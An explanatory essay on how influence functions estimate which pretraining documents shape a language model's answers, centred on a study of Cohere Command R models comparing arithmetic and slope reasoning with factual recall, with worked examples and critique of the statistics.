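# What Pretraining Data Language Models Draw On When They Reason

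## The question, and how a document's influence is measured

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The first and largest stage of building one is pretraining, in which the network processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to predict each token from the ones before it. After pretraining, the model can often work through a calculation in writing and reach the right answer, even though nobody programmed arithmetic into it. Researchers disagree about which parts of the training text make this possible. Resolving that disagreement would help show how far a model's abilities extend beyond the problems in its training text.

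In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model to calculate (7 - 4) * 7 and to think step by step. The model wrote that 7 - 4 = 3, then that 3 * 7 = 21, and gave 21 as the answer. Researchers call these written steps a reasoning trace, and they call the prompt and the model's completion together a query.

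On one account, the model has stored "7 - 4 = 3" and "3 * 7 = 21" as separate facts, just as it has stored the height of Mount Everest, and it combines them. This is retrieval, which here means reproducing something stored in the model's own weights, not searching an outside database. On the rival account, the model has learned a method of working out the brackets and then multiplying the result, which would work just as well for (11 - 5) * 8.

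Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used arithmetic questions with numbers between 0 and 20. Only 210 subtractions of whole numbers in that range have a positive result, and a large body of text surely contains most of them many times over. A model could therefore conceivably retrieve the answers, although the researchers remark in a blog post on the work that retrieval would be a poor strategy for a subject with as much structure as arithmetic. Ruis reports expecting, at the start of the project, that the models were recalling answers.

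The accounts also don't fully exclude each other. A child can recall 3 * 7 = 21 from the times tables and still follow a rule about brackets, and a model could do the same.

### What each account predicts about the training data

If the model retrieves the facts it needs, the few documents that contain "7 - 4 = 3" or "3 * 7 = 21" should strongly influence the completion, and nearly all other text should have almost no influence. A different few documents should matter for (11 - 5) * 8, which requires 11 - 5 = 6 and 6 * 8 = 48.

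If the model applies a method, the useful documents should be procedural, meaning that they describe or apply that method. For a sum with brackets, they might be worksheets that solve similar problems with other numbers, explanations of the order of operations, or programs that carry it out. Each document should contribute only a little to any one answer, and one that helps with one such sum should help to a similar degree with many others. Ruis and colleagues propose that generalisable reasoning should show this pattern, although a shared page layout could in principle produce some of it too.

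Nobody knows in advance how concentrated influence should be to count as "concentrated", so the predictions need a baseline. Ruis and colleagues used factual questions, such as the name and height of the tallest mountain in the world. A model without search tools can answer these only from memory, so its answers show what retrieval looks like in the training data, which can then be compared with arithmetic.

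### Why held-out questions no longer settle the matter

An older way to tell whether a machine learning model has memorized answers or learned how to find them is to train it on some questions and test it on others. If it answers the test questions correctly, it cannot be repeating answers it saw in training. This reasoning holds only if the experimenter can be sure that neither the test questions nor close copies of them were in the training data.

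Pretraining corpora are now too large for a person to read through, so nobody can be sure whether they contain test questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a corpus of 22 trillion tokens drawn from web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. The team generated roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining, and one of the released datasets consists of 4.46 terabytes of mathematical solutions, rewrites and dialogue.

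Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in training data. Developers try to remove it with filters that look for matching strings. GPT-3's filter, for instance, looked for runs of 13 tokens shared with a test question. These filters catch verbatim copies well. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for what the filters miss. They call a training item a semantic duplicate if it has the same underlying logic as a test question, however it is worded, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, one of their test questions asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained another function that does this with different variable names and a different way of stepping through the list.

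The study searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public, and all of its later training data. It found semantic duplicates for every question in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the questions in a test drawn from the competitive programming site CodeForces. No single published filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates found. The counts rely on a language model to judge what counts as a duplicate, but on a hand-checked sample the model missed more duplicates than it wrongly flagged, so the true counts are probably higher.

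Elementary arithmetic is even harder to filter out. A filter meant to remove every statement that 7 - 4 = 3 would have to remove school worksheets, invoices and sports reports, and it would probably still miss the same statement written out in words in Portuguese.

A model's success doesn't decide between the accounts either. John Pavlus's essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) sets models' gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad beside a critique from Apple researchers who called such reasoning an illusion, and treats the science as far from settled. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a model could have produced any particular output in many ways, from simple memorization to creative problem solving. Grosse, Bae and colleagues therefore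 set test scores aside and traced outputs back to the training text, an approach that Ruis and colleagues adopted.

### Attribution as a counterfactual

Training-data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if a training example were absent or weighted differently, a definition close to the one in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). This counterfactual can be tested by removing one document from the training set, retraining the model from scratch, and comparing the two models. If the retrained model assigns a lower probability to "7 - 4 = 3, 3 * 7 = 21", the document helped produce that completion, and the size of the drop measures how much.

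This differs from asking which documents resemble the completion, because a document can contain the same sum and still have little influence. If ten thousand documents state that 3 * 7 = 21, removing one changes almost nothing, so even a model that only recalls the answer would seem to depend only slightly on each one. This complicates the predictions above, because low influence per document is weaker evidence against recall by itself than when combined with evidence of what the most influential documents contain.

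Running the experiment itself is infeasible because it takes one full training run per document, and pretraining accounts for most of the computation that goes into a modern model. Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation on the already trained model. The idea comes from robust statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Grosse and colleagues then made it workable for language models of up to 52 billion parameters.

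### The formula

Let θ be the model's parameters and L(x, θ) the loss on a document x, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the document's tokens. The loss is lower when the model predicts the document better. Training adjusts θ to minimize the average loss over all documents. At the minimum, the slope of the average loss is zero in every direction.

Now give document x a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises the average loss plus ε times L(x, θ). The lowest point shifts slightly. At the new lowest point the slope of the new total must again be zero, and differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives

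H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(x, θ) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

This expression describes how the parameters move as the document gains weight. What matters here is the effect of that movement on a particular completion, so let f(θ) be the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the completion, given the prompt. The chain rule then yields the influence of the document on the completion:

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

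The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the rate at which a quantity rises as that parameter increases. So ∇f gives the changes to the parameters that would make the completion more probable, and ∇L(x, θ) gives the changes that would make the model predict document x worse. The minus sign is there because training on x pushes the parameters the opposite way. The raised T means to multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products. If training on x pushes the parameters in a direction that also makes the completion more probable, the result, including the minus sign, is positive.

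H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes the loss's curvature. In some directions the loss rises steeply when the parameters leave their trained values, because much other text depends on those values, while in others it stays nearly flat. Multiplying by the inverse of H divides a document's push in each direction by the curvature in that direction. A document that pushes hard in a steep direction may therefore move the parameters less than one that pushes gently in a flat direction.

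When f is the log-probability, a positive score means that the document raised it. Papers write this differently. Ruis and colleagues describe f as the cross-entropy loss, which has the opposite sign, but they also interpret a positive score as a gain in log-probability. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the loss on the query and drops the minus sign, which gives the same score.

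### A worked example

For example, a model might have only two parameters, with curvature 4 for the first, curvature 1 for the second and no interaction between them, so that H = diag(4, 1). If ∇f = (−1, −1), lowering either parameter makes the completion more probable. Document A has the loss gradient (2, 0), so training on it pushes the first parameter down. Document B has the loss gradient (0, 1), so training on it pushes the second parameter down, half as hard.

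If we ignore curvature and treat H as the identity matrix, document A scores −[(−1)(2) + (−1)(0)] = 2 and document B scores 1 by the same formula, so A looks twice as important. If we include curvature, the inverse of H divides the first entry of each gradient by 4 and the second by 1. A's gradient becomes (0.5, 0) and its score falls to 0.5, while B's gradient and score stay the same, so B now scores higher than A.

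| Document | Loss gradient | Score ignoring curvature | Score with curvature | Score per nat, 5-nat completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

A direct calculation confirms the result for A. Near its minimum, the average loss rises by about 2a² when the first parameter changes by a from its trained value. Including document A with a weight of 1 adds 2a to the loss. The sum 2a² + 2a is lowest at a = −0.5, so the parameter decreases by 0.5 and the log-probability of the completion rises by 0.5. A third document with the loss gradient (0, −1) would score −1, and including it would make the completion less probable.

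The example sets the document's weight to 1 to keep the numbers simple. In a training set of N documents, one further copy has a weight of 1/N, which is the same for every document and so doesn't change their ranking. Grosse and colleagues interpret a reported score of 1 to mean that adding one copy raises the completion's log-probability by 1, which makes the completion about 2.7 times as probable. Real scores are far smaller than those in the table. Among the eight queries whose scores they plotted, values above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1.

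The table's last column makes scores comparable between completions. A long reasoning trace has more log-probability to gain or lose than a two-word answer, so Ruis and colleagues divide each score by the completion's information content, which is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. A completion of 5 nats has a probability of about 1 in 148, and dividing by 5 turns the scores of 0.5 and 1 into 0.1 and 0.2 per nat. The division doesn't change the order of documents for any one query, but it can considerably change comparisons between queries, because it raises the scores of completions to which the model already assigned a high probability.

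### Estimating the curvature

The derivation assumes that training ends exactly at a minimum of the loss. Developers of large models stop earlier, when the loss may still be flat or curve downwards in some directions, which leaves the inverse of the Hessian undefined or misleading. Grosse and colleagues therefore use a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which has no negative curvature, and add a small constant to its diagonal. The score then approximates what would happen if the model instead fit the document a little better while its parameters and predictions stayed close to where they were. Critics doubt how well this matches real retraining.

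The other obstacle is the size of the curvature matrix, which has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it would have 49 quintillion entries, too many for any computer to store, let alone invert. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses a much smaller approximation. It treats the network's layers as independent, so each layer has its own block of the matrix. Within a layer, it assumes that the incoming signals are statistically independent of the gradients at the layer's output, so two small matrices can approximate the block. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 2 million in total. The eigenvalue correction then re-measures the curvature along each of the directions derived from the small matrices, which adds another million numbers.

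There is reasonably good evidence, mostly from small models, that estimating curvature more accurately improves influence scores. Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with the plain product of gradients, which ignores curvature. EK-FAC came closer to the local counterfactual on every task they tried, including one with a language model of 810 million parameters. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and found that better curvature estimates consistently gave better influence scores. Most of the error came from the curvature strengths that the eigenvalue correction adjusts. However, Sindlinger and colleagues, who worked with compressed gradients on GPT-2-type models, saw no clear benefit from the correction and left it out.

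Ruis and colleagues also simplified the EK-FAC calculation, as Grosse and colleagues had, by computing influence only through the feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation separately. They treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed. Even so, Ruis and colleagues had to estimate about 70 billion curvature numbers for their 7-billion-parameter model.

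Multiplying the query's gradient by the inverse curvature first saves a great deal of computation, because this is done only once and the result can then be compared with each document's gradient. The document gradients remain the bottleneck, since every document needs its own pass through the model. Ranking an entire pretraining corpus for one query would take about as much compute as pretraining, so Ruis and colleagues sampled 5 million documents and scored all their queries against them in one pass over the sample.

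## The 2024 Command R study: how influence is spread over documents

Ruis and colleagues studied two models from Cohere's Command R series, one with 7 billion parameters (7B) and one with 35 billion (35B), and presented their study at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. Cohere trained both models on the same data, so differences between their influential documents can't come from differences in the training text.

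The researchers drew the sample of 5 million documents by going through the training data in the order the models had processed it and picking six sequences at random from each batch. A batch is the group of sequences a model processes before it updates its parameters. The sample therefore has a similar mix of sources to the whole corpus and covers every stage of pretraining. Each document is 512 tokens long, for a total of about 2.5 billion tokens. They kept the documents short because longer passages usually cover several topics and are hard to interpret.

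Each query's gradient takes about as much memory as the model itself. Even when compressed, only about a hundred gradients fit in memory during the single pass over the documents. The study therefore uses 100 queries per model. Of these, 40 are factual, 40 require reasoning and 20 are controls. With two models and 5 million documents, this comes to a billion scores.

### The queries

For the reasoning queries, Ruis and colleagues chose mathematical tasks on which a model got at least 80 of 100 questions right when asked to think step by step. The 7B model passed on two-step arithmetic, such as (7 - 4) * 7, and on calculating the slope of the line through two points. The 35B model passed on slopes and on linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91. Each task contributed 20 queries, and both models received the same 20 slope questions.

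The models reached 80% only on restricted versions of these tasks, as Ruis and colleagues explain in their blog post. The arithmetic questions stay between 0 and 20 and always have positive answers. The slope and linear equation questions use numbers up to 100. Slope answers can be negative, but answers to the linear equations must be positive, and the unknown must be called x because the 35B model did worse with other letters. No answer is a fraction. Some completions are still wrong. In one slope question from the blog post, both models took reasonable steps but got the sign wrong. The scores measure influence on the model's completion, whether or not it is correct.

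The factual queries cover common knowledge, such as the capital of Belgium, and more obscure facts, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened. The researchers chose them so that each model answered half correctly and half incorrectly. Sixteen of the 40 queries are the same for both models.

The controls resemble the other queries but need neither stored facts nor reasoning. One states that the slope of a line is -22, then asks for the slope and tells the model to think step by step. Another describes a mountain called Wirtu on the planet Zog, gives its height as 29,029 feet (the height of Mount Everest) and asks how tall it is. The model only has to copy the answer from the question. Ten controls imitate reasoning queries and ten imitate factual ones. If the controls produce the same pattern of influence as the real queries, neither reasoning nor recall can be its cause.

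### Two versions of each model

Each score combines gradients from two versions of a model. The document gradients and the curvature come from the base model, which was only pretrained. The completions and the query gradients come from a version that Cohere trained further on example prompts and responses (supervised fine-tuning). The researchers used this version for the completions because the base models are much worse at following instructions.

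The influence formula takes both gradients at the same parameter values, so mixing the two versions is reasonable only if fine-tuning left the relevant parts of the model largely unchanged. Ruis and colleagues support this assumption by citing earlier work in which fine-tuning mainly strengthened abilities that a model already had.

The study also did not score the fine-tuning data. The 7B model often begins an arithmetic trace with "First, let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses", and it may have learned that opening from fine-tuning examples. Grosse and colleagues had a similar limitation because they used pretrained models to trace responses written by a fine-tuned assistant. They interpret their scores as showing which texts helped make a response part of the model's repertoire before fine-tuning, not why the fine-tuned assistant chose that response over another.

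### Correlations between queries

A document that teaches a method should help with every question that needs the method. To test this, Ruis and colleagues compared the 5 million scores for each query with the 5 million scores for every other query. They measured the agreement with Pearson's R, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

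The correlation between influence scores was very high when two questions needed the same procedure and the model laid out its steps in the same way. In one pair, the 35B model calculated the slope through (94, 62) and (95, 19) for one question and through (90, 20) and (94, 64) for the other. The two completions differ almost only in their numbers, and their influence scores correlate at 0.89. The highest correlation the researchers describe, 0.96, is between two arithmetic questions that both require subtracting 4 and then multiplying by 7 but have different answers.

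Two slope questions to the 7B model correlate at only 0.55, although both have the answer -22 and they share a step. The researchers attribute the low correlation to formatting, since one completion has fewer line breaks. The paper's appendix gives two differently worded completions by the 7B model for one of these questions, so it isn't certain how much the layouts differed.

The lookalikes show how much correlation arises without any reasoning. One slope question and its lookalike correlate at 0.2, according to Ruis and colleagues. The 7B model's slope questions correlate with one another at 0.32 on average, but their average correlation with the control that gives the slope as -22 is 0.05. Two controls with almost the same wording, about children on a bus and marbles in a jar, correlate at 0.38. Most pairs of factual questions hardly correlate, with averages of 0.06 for the 7B model and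 0.03 for the 35B model. The main exception is a pair that asks for the chemical symbol for gold and the name of a housefly's larva. These correlate at 0.63, apparently because both answers are one short sentence that ends with a word in quotation marks.

The average correlation for slopes is weaker than the best examples. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of scores have in common, which is about 80% at 0.89 but only about 10% at 0.32.

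To separate the effect of the method from that of superficial similarity, Ruis and colleagues found the highest correlation between each type of question and queries of other types. They then counted how many pairs of questions within the type had a higher correlation. For the 35B model's slope questions, this threshold was 0.30.

| Model | Type of question | Pairs above the threshold | Share of pairs | Highest correlation |
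|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Arithmetic | 84 of 190 | 44% | 0.96 |
| 7B | Slopes | 120 of 190 | 63% | 0.88 |
| 35B | Slopes | 138 of 190 | 73% | 0.96 |
| 35B | Linear equations | 34 of 190 | 18% | 0.95 |
| 7B | Factual | 5 of 780 | 0.6% | 0.63 |
| 35B | Factual | 0 of 780 | 0% | n/a |

Linear equations are the exception among the reasoning tasks. Their average correlation is 0.16, and the researchers conclude that superficial features explain most of it. They link this to the 35B model's weaker performance on the task, since it could solve the equations only when the unknown was x. The link is plausible, but three tasks and two models provide little evidence to test it.

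The correlations also held only within each task. A document's score for a slope question hardly predicted its score for an arithmetic question or a linear equation, although all three involve subtraction and two involve division. Ruis and colleagues therefore report no evidence that the models apply what they learn from documents about one kind of problem to another kind. If the documents teach methods, they teach narrow ones, such as how to find a slope, rather than a general ability to reason in steps.

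### What a correlation can show

The paper reports very small p-values for the correlations within a task, but in a sample this large, p-values are much less informative than the size of the correlations. If the 5 million documents were independent, a correlation of just 0.0013 would have a p-value of about 0.004.

The influence formula also limits what a large correlation can reveal. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two queries, and let C be the covariance matrix of the document gradients, which describes how they vary together across the sample. The covariance between the two queries' scores is then

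g₁ᵀ H⁻¹ C H⁻¹ g₂

The documents enter this expression only through C, which summarizes all 5 million of them. If two queries have the same gradient, every document has the same score for both, and the correlation is exactly 1 even if many of the scores are wrong. A correlation of 0.89 therefore means that training text in general affects the two completions in nearly the same way. It doesn't identify the documents that helped or show that they contain a method.

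Documents that make a completion less likely also have influence, and they get negative scores. Two of the 35B model's controls, one about the slope of a line and one about bananas on a tree, have very different completions, but their influence scores still correlate at 0.35. Ruis and colleagues found that this correlation came mainly from documents with negative scores, where it was 0.44, compared with about 0.2 for documents with positive scores. Text unlike a chat model's answer might lower the probability of both completions.

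The researchers also noticed that the particular numbers in a question had little effect on the correlations. They suggest that the attention layers may determine which numbers the model writes. The calculation treats these layers as fixed, so it would miss documents that influence the numbers through them. The correlations would then mostly reflect the wording around the numbers and overstate how much two questions depend on the same text.

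### The size of influence

If a model retrieves a fact, a few documents containing that fact should have high scores. Ruis and colleagues therefore added up the scores of the most helpful documents for each query, such as the top 20% of those with positive scores. All scores are per nat.

At every cutoff in the ranking, the total was higher for most factual questions than for the reasoning questions. It also varied much more among the factual questions, a few of which had lower totals than the reasoning questions. Both differences were larger for the 35B model. The results were similar for documents with negative scores, and when the researchers added the scores of a fixed number of documents instead of a percentage.

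They conclude that the models depend less on each document when reasoning than when recalling facts. They say the factual totals vary more because the relevant documents are rare. A random sample will certainly include plenty of arithmetic, but it may not include a page about the Beinecke Library.

The controls make this explanation less convincing. Both sets of lookalikes also had higher and more variable totals than the reasoning queries, even though the model could copy their answers from the question without retrieving a fact. High influence per nat is therefore not a reliable sign of retrieval, which also makes low influence per nat weaker evidence against it.

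The length of the completions may account for part of the difference. Suppose a reasoning trace has ten parts, each with an information content of 1 nat, and a document raises the log-probability of just one part by 0.02. Its score is 0.02 divided by 10, or 0.002 per nat. If the completion were only that part, the same document would score 0.02 per nat. A long trace can therefore have low scores even if the model retrieves every part of it, because each part depends on different documents. The slope traces in the paper are many lines long, while most of the printed control completions are one or two sentences. Comparing traces with equally long factual answers would show how much length matters.

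The reasoning totals may also vary little because the queries are so alike. Each model's 40 reasoning queries consist of two sets of 20, and the queries within each set follow the same template, so their totals should be similar. The factual questions range from chemistry to Shakespeare. If they had all asked about the capitals of countries, their totals might have varied less too.

Ruis and colleagues consider another explanation, which would reverse their conclusion. The models might depend on documents so rare that the sample contains none of them, which would make all the reasoning scores low. The researchers think this unlikely because the most influential documents in the sample are clearly relevant to the questions and the scores for similar questions correlate. They add that a model would hardly need rare documents to learn to subtract and multiply small numbers. This argument is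 persuasive for arithmetic between 0 and 20 but weaker for the slope questions, where a particular step such as 47 - 28 = 19 is much less common in ordinary text than 7 - 4 = 3.

### Concentration at the top of the ranking

The size of the scores doesn't determine how unevenly they are distributed. For example, the three most helpful documents might score 10, 8 and 6 for a factual question and 3, 2 and 1 for a reasoning question. The reasoning scores are all lower but more concentrated, because the top document accounts for 50% of their total, compared with 42% for the factual question.

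Ruis and colleagues found that influence in the 35B model was more concentrated for reasoning than for facts, the opposite of what the retrieval account implies. They fitted a power law to the 500 highest scores for each query to measure how quickly the scores fall with rank. For questions the 35B model answered correctly, the scores were proportional to the rank raised to the power -0.36 for reasoning and -0.32 for facts. At those rates, the document at rank 500 has about 11% of the top document's score for a reasoning question and about 14% for a factual one. For the 7B model's correct answers, the exponents were -0.36 and -0.34, and for its wrong answers there was practically no difference between reasoning and facts.

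The gap is small, and the statistical test probably overstates the evidence for it. The researchers report a p-value below 0.05 for the 35B model's correct answers, but their test treats each query as an independent observation. Many of the slope queries have almost the same scores, so 20 of them provide much less evidence than 20 unrelated questions would.

One possible explanation from Ruis and colleagues is that a model has to encounter a fact many times before it memorizes it, so the influence on a factual answer is spread over those encounters. They observe that the answer to a factual question often appears in several of its most influential documents, which supports this explanation. They also point out that most of the pretraining data is web pages and news articles, which are more likely to contain relevant facts than relevant mathematics, so useful documents for factual questions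 may extend further down the ranking.

If the explanation from repetition is right, influence should be more concentrated for obscure facts than for common ones, because obscure facts appear in fewer documents. The 35B model's factual questions were much more obscure than the 7B model's, but its exponent for correct answers was -0.32, compared with -0.34 for the 7B model, which is a slight difference in the wrong direction. This result doesn't support the explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, since the comparison is between two different models and the difference is within the spread of the data.

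Even if the explanation is right, it weakens the original test. If retrieving a well-known fact also draws on many documents, the shape of the distribution is not evidence for one account over the other.

The remaining possibility is noise. The query whose scores fell most steeply, with an exponent of -0.45, asked the 35B model for the slope of the line through (41, 23) and (18, 92). Its most influential document was a web page about a 1946 lunar eclipse seen from an island in Kiribati, apparently unrelated to the question. Ruis and colleagues found no other query whose top document was unrelated, but seemingly irrelevant documents appeared elsewhere in the 35B model's rankings, though not in the 7B model's. Grosse and colleagues had seen similar cases in which nearly all of a document's influence came from a handful of tokens. They couldn't tell whether the method had made an error or the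 documents really had an effect.

The researchers doubt that noise explains the difference, because it should affect factual and reasoning queries equally. But the genuine scores for reasoning queries are lower, so errors of the same size would distort their rankings more and could easily push a few stray documents to the top.

### The 7B and 35B models compared

The two models share 36 prompts, 16 factual and 20 slope questions. Ruis and colleagues compared the two models' scores for each shared prompt and found an average correlation of only 0.02, or 0.03 for the slope questions alone. The highest correlation was 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium that both models answered in identical words, and every other prompt was below 0.11.

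This result fits poorly with the idea that certain documents teach the procedure. The two models learned from the same text and can both calculate slopes, so one would expect such documents to help both. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the 35B model relies on very different pretraining data than the smaller model does. They connect this to an earlier finding by Grosse and colleagues that larger models draw on text with a more abstract relation to the query.

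In that earlier work, a word problem asked how many hair clips someone had sold. For a model with 810 million parameters, a highly ranked document was a legal text about clips on an elevator cable, which shares a word with the problem but contains no mathematics. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top documents contained worked mathematical problems. However, the larger of these models is 64 times the size of the smaller one, while the 35B model is only five times the size of the 7B model. The explanation also fits factual questions poorly. Grosse and colleagues found that for simple factual queries, the top 100 documents often contained the necessary information at every model size, yet the results for the Command R models hardly agree on factual questions either.

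Retraining experiments also suggest that size alone doesn't make models depend on completely different data. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different training sets and measured each model's loss on six collections of test text. Training sets that were good for small models were generally good for large ones, even when the small model had used 175 times less computation. The agreement was weaker on two question-answering tests, one of them TriviaQA. They also found that, in image classifiers, the individual training images that helped small models most overlapped heavily with those that helped large models most.

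These experiments make it less likely that a fivefold difference in model size would by itself reduce the correlation to 0.02. They don't directly contradict that result, because Khaddaj and colleagues exchanged entire language training sets, whereas Ruis and colleagues scored single documents. Two models could both benefit from a collection of mathematics pages and still differ in how much they gained from each page.

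Randomness in training is another likely cause. Two training runs of the same model on the same data can start from different random parameters or process the documents in a different order. *f-INE* (2025) measures how much a training example's score varies over three runs with different random seeds. It introduces a method whose scores vary 64% less than those of LESS, an existing gradient-based method. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the true effect of leaving out one document is itself highly sensitive to randomness in retraining, so even an exact calculation would not remove the problem.

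The correlation of 0.02 therefore lacks a baseline. If two 7B models trained with different random seeds also correlated at about 0.02, the figure would reflect the instability of individual scores and would not be evidence about model size. If they correlated at 0.5, Ruis and colleagues' explanation would be much more plausible. Training a second 7B model just for this comparison would be expensive, but researchers could run the same test on smaller models.

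Other differences between the two calculations probably matter less. The researchers simplified the curvature more coarsely for the 35B model than for the 7B model. When they tried both versions on a model with 124 million parameters, the scores correlated with those of a fuller calculation at 0.93 and 0.95, so the coarser simplification seems to change the scores little. The models also worded most of their answers differently, which clearly affects the scores, but the scores for their identical answers about Belgium still correlated at only 0.19.

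Document scores can correlate strongly within one model and weakly between models. Two slope questions with the same layout have nearly the same gradient in the 35B model, so they share any errors in the document scores. The 7B model has different parameters, so its errors may differ. The correlation of 0.89 therefore does not guarantee that any single document's score is reliable.

Ruis and colleagues also compared the two models' scores on the shared prompts, using the 50,000 most helpful documents. For factual questions, 81% of the scores were larger for the 35B model, and they were 1.9 times as large on average. For reasoning questions, the figures were 54% and 1.3 times. The researchers take this to mean that the larger model learns more from the same documents, especially about facts.

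If the 35B model's scores were simply on a larger scale, its positive and negative scores would both be larger. This can't explain the factual result, because among the 50,000 most harmful documents for factual questions, the 35B model's scores were on average only 0.85 times as large as the 7B model's. For reasoning, the negative scores were 1.53 times as large, so both kinds increased and a difference of scale remains a possible explanation.

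The two models' rankings are much more similar for a small group of documents at the top. Each model has a list of the 100 most influential documents for each of the 20 slope questions. The researchers found 18 documents that show how to calculate a slope in the 7B model's lists and 8 in the 35B model's, with six appearing in both. Chance can't explain this overlap, because the 7B model's lists can contain at most 2,000 different documents, or 0.04% of the sample.

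Before making these lists, the researchers divided each score by the size of the document's gradient, which lowers the rank of documents that have a large effect on almost everything. This may have removed some of the noise that remains in the overall correlation. A correlation over 5 million documents also depends mostly on text that has nothing to do with slopes. The two models' scores could differ completely on that text even if both models learned the procedure from the same few pages.

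## The 2024 Command R study: what the influential documents contain

Ruis and colleagues examined the text of the highest-ranked documents to see whether they supplied answers or demonstrated methods, which can't be determined from influence scores alone. They used the rankings in which they had divided each score by the size of the document's gradient.

### The search for answers

The researchers first searched each query's top 100 documents for keywords. They wrote the keywords for factual questions by hand. For a question about the world's smallest mammal, the bumblebee bat, the list included "bumblebee bat" but also "bee" and "small". A program generated the keywords for reasoning questions. Its list for 5x + 21 = 91 had dozens of entries, from "91 minus 21 equals 70" to just the number 5. One keyword was enough for a hit, so many hits were false, and the researchers read every hit to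 find the real answers.

They then gave the top 500 documents for each query to Command R+, a Cohere model with about 100 billion parameters, and asked it whether each document contained the answer. For reasoning questions, they asked about the individual steps. Under the instructions, the step 4 + 2 = 6 counted if it appeared in words, in a different order (2 + 4 = 6) or inside a longer calculation, but the related sum 6 - 2 = 4 did not count. The researchers checked the hits by hand. Command R+ had found every answer they already knew about, as well as others.

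A factual answer had to appear in full in a single document. The steps of a reasoning answer could come from different documents, but every step had to appear in the top 500. The last two columns of the table come from a wider search, described below.

| Model and queries | Correctly answered queries with the answer in the top 500 | Documents found with an answer or a step | Of these, in the top 1,000 |
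|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, factual | 55% | 73 | 35 (48%) |
| 7B, reasoning | 7.4% | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| 35B, factual | 30% | 17 | 15 (88%) |
| 35B, reasoning | 0% | 7 | 4 (57%) |

Ruis and colleagues explain in their blog post that the percentages cover only the queries that the model answered correctly. The 7.4% is two queries out of 27, so the 7B model apparently got 27 of its 40 reasoning queries right. On the same basis, 55% is 11 of the 20 factual queries that the 7B model got right, and 30% is 6 of the 20 that the 35B model got right.

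Of the factual queries that each model got wrong, the researchers found the correct answer in the influential documents for only one. This is expected if the method works, because the scores measure influence on what the model wrote, and a page with the right answer should not make a wrong one more likely.

The requirement to find every step makes the contrast between facts and reasoning look larger than it is. Suppose the 7B model retrieves arithmetic steps as it retrieves facts, so that each step has a 55% chance of appearing in the top 500. If the steps are independent, both steps of an arithmetic query would appear about 30% of the time. A slope query needs two subtractions and a division, and all three would appear about 17% of the time. Among 27 queries, between four and eight would have a complete answer, compared with the two that the researchers found. The same calculation for the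 35B model, with a 30% chance per step, gives only about two complete answers among 40 queries, so it is not very surprising that the researchers found none.

### Answers that ranked lower

The answers might also be missing from the top 500 because they are missing from the sample. To check this, Ruis and colleagues searched a random part of the 5 million documents. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries, they found the answer to a step in documents outside the top 500, and for one query they found the answers to both steps. For the slope and linear equation queries, they found the answers to only three steps. The evidence that answers were available but had little influence therefore comes almost entirely from the 7B model's arithmetic queries.

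The last two columns of the table count single documents, so they avoid the problem of requiring every step. For the 7B model, 21% of the documents with a reasoning step ranked in the top 1,000 (the top 0.02%), compared with 48% of those with a factual answer. If the documents were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. But they aren't all independent, because several documents often contain the same answer. For example, the name and height of Mount Everest appear in the documents at ranks 1, 4, 6 and 7 for that question. For the 35B model, the counts were 4 of 7 and 15 of 17, and a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in eight.

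The way the researchers collected these documents is a bigger problem than the small numbers. The totals appear to combine a thorough search of the top 500 with a partial search of everything else, so the 88% doesn't mean that 88% of all documents with a factual answer rank high. A more complete search would probably have found many more low-ranking documents and lowered all four percentages, perhaps by different amounts.

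A document picked at random has a 0.02% chance of being in the top 1,000, so even 21% is about a thousand times the chance rate. Some of this excess comes from searching the top-ranked documents more thoroughly, but probably not all of it. Retrieval would explain the rest, but so would a general benefit from pages full of arithmetic, since such pages contain many small sums. Comparing similar pages of arithmetic with and without the particular sum could separate the two explanations.

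Documents containing correct steps varied widely in influence. For the query (5 + 4) * 2, the document ranked 2,140th was a post about a number puzzle that includes "4+5=9" among dozens of other sums. Ruis and colleagues present it as an answer that was not highly influential, but that rank is in the top 0.05% of the sample. The one complete answer from the wider search was spread over documents at ranks 896,542 and 4,997,351. The document at rank 4,997,351 was among the 3,000 most harmful for its query, even though it contained a correct step.

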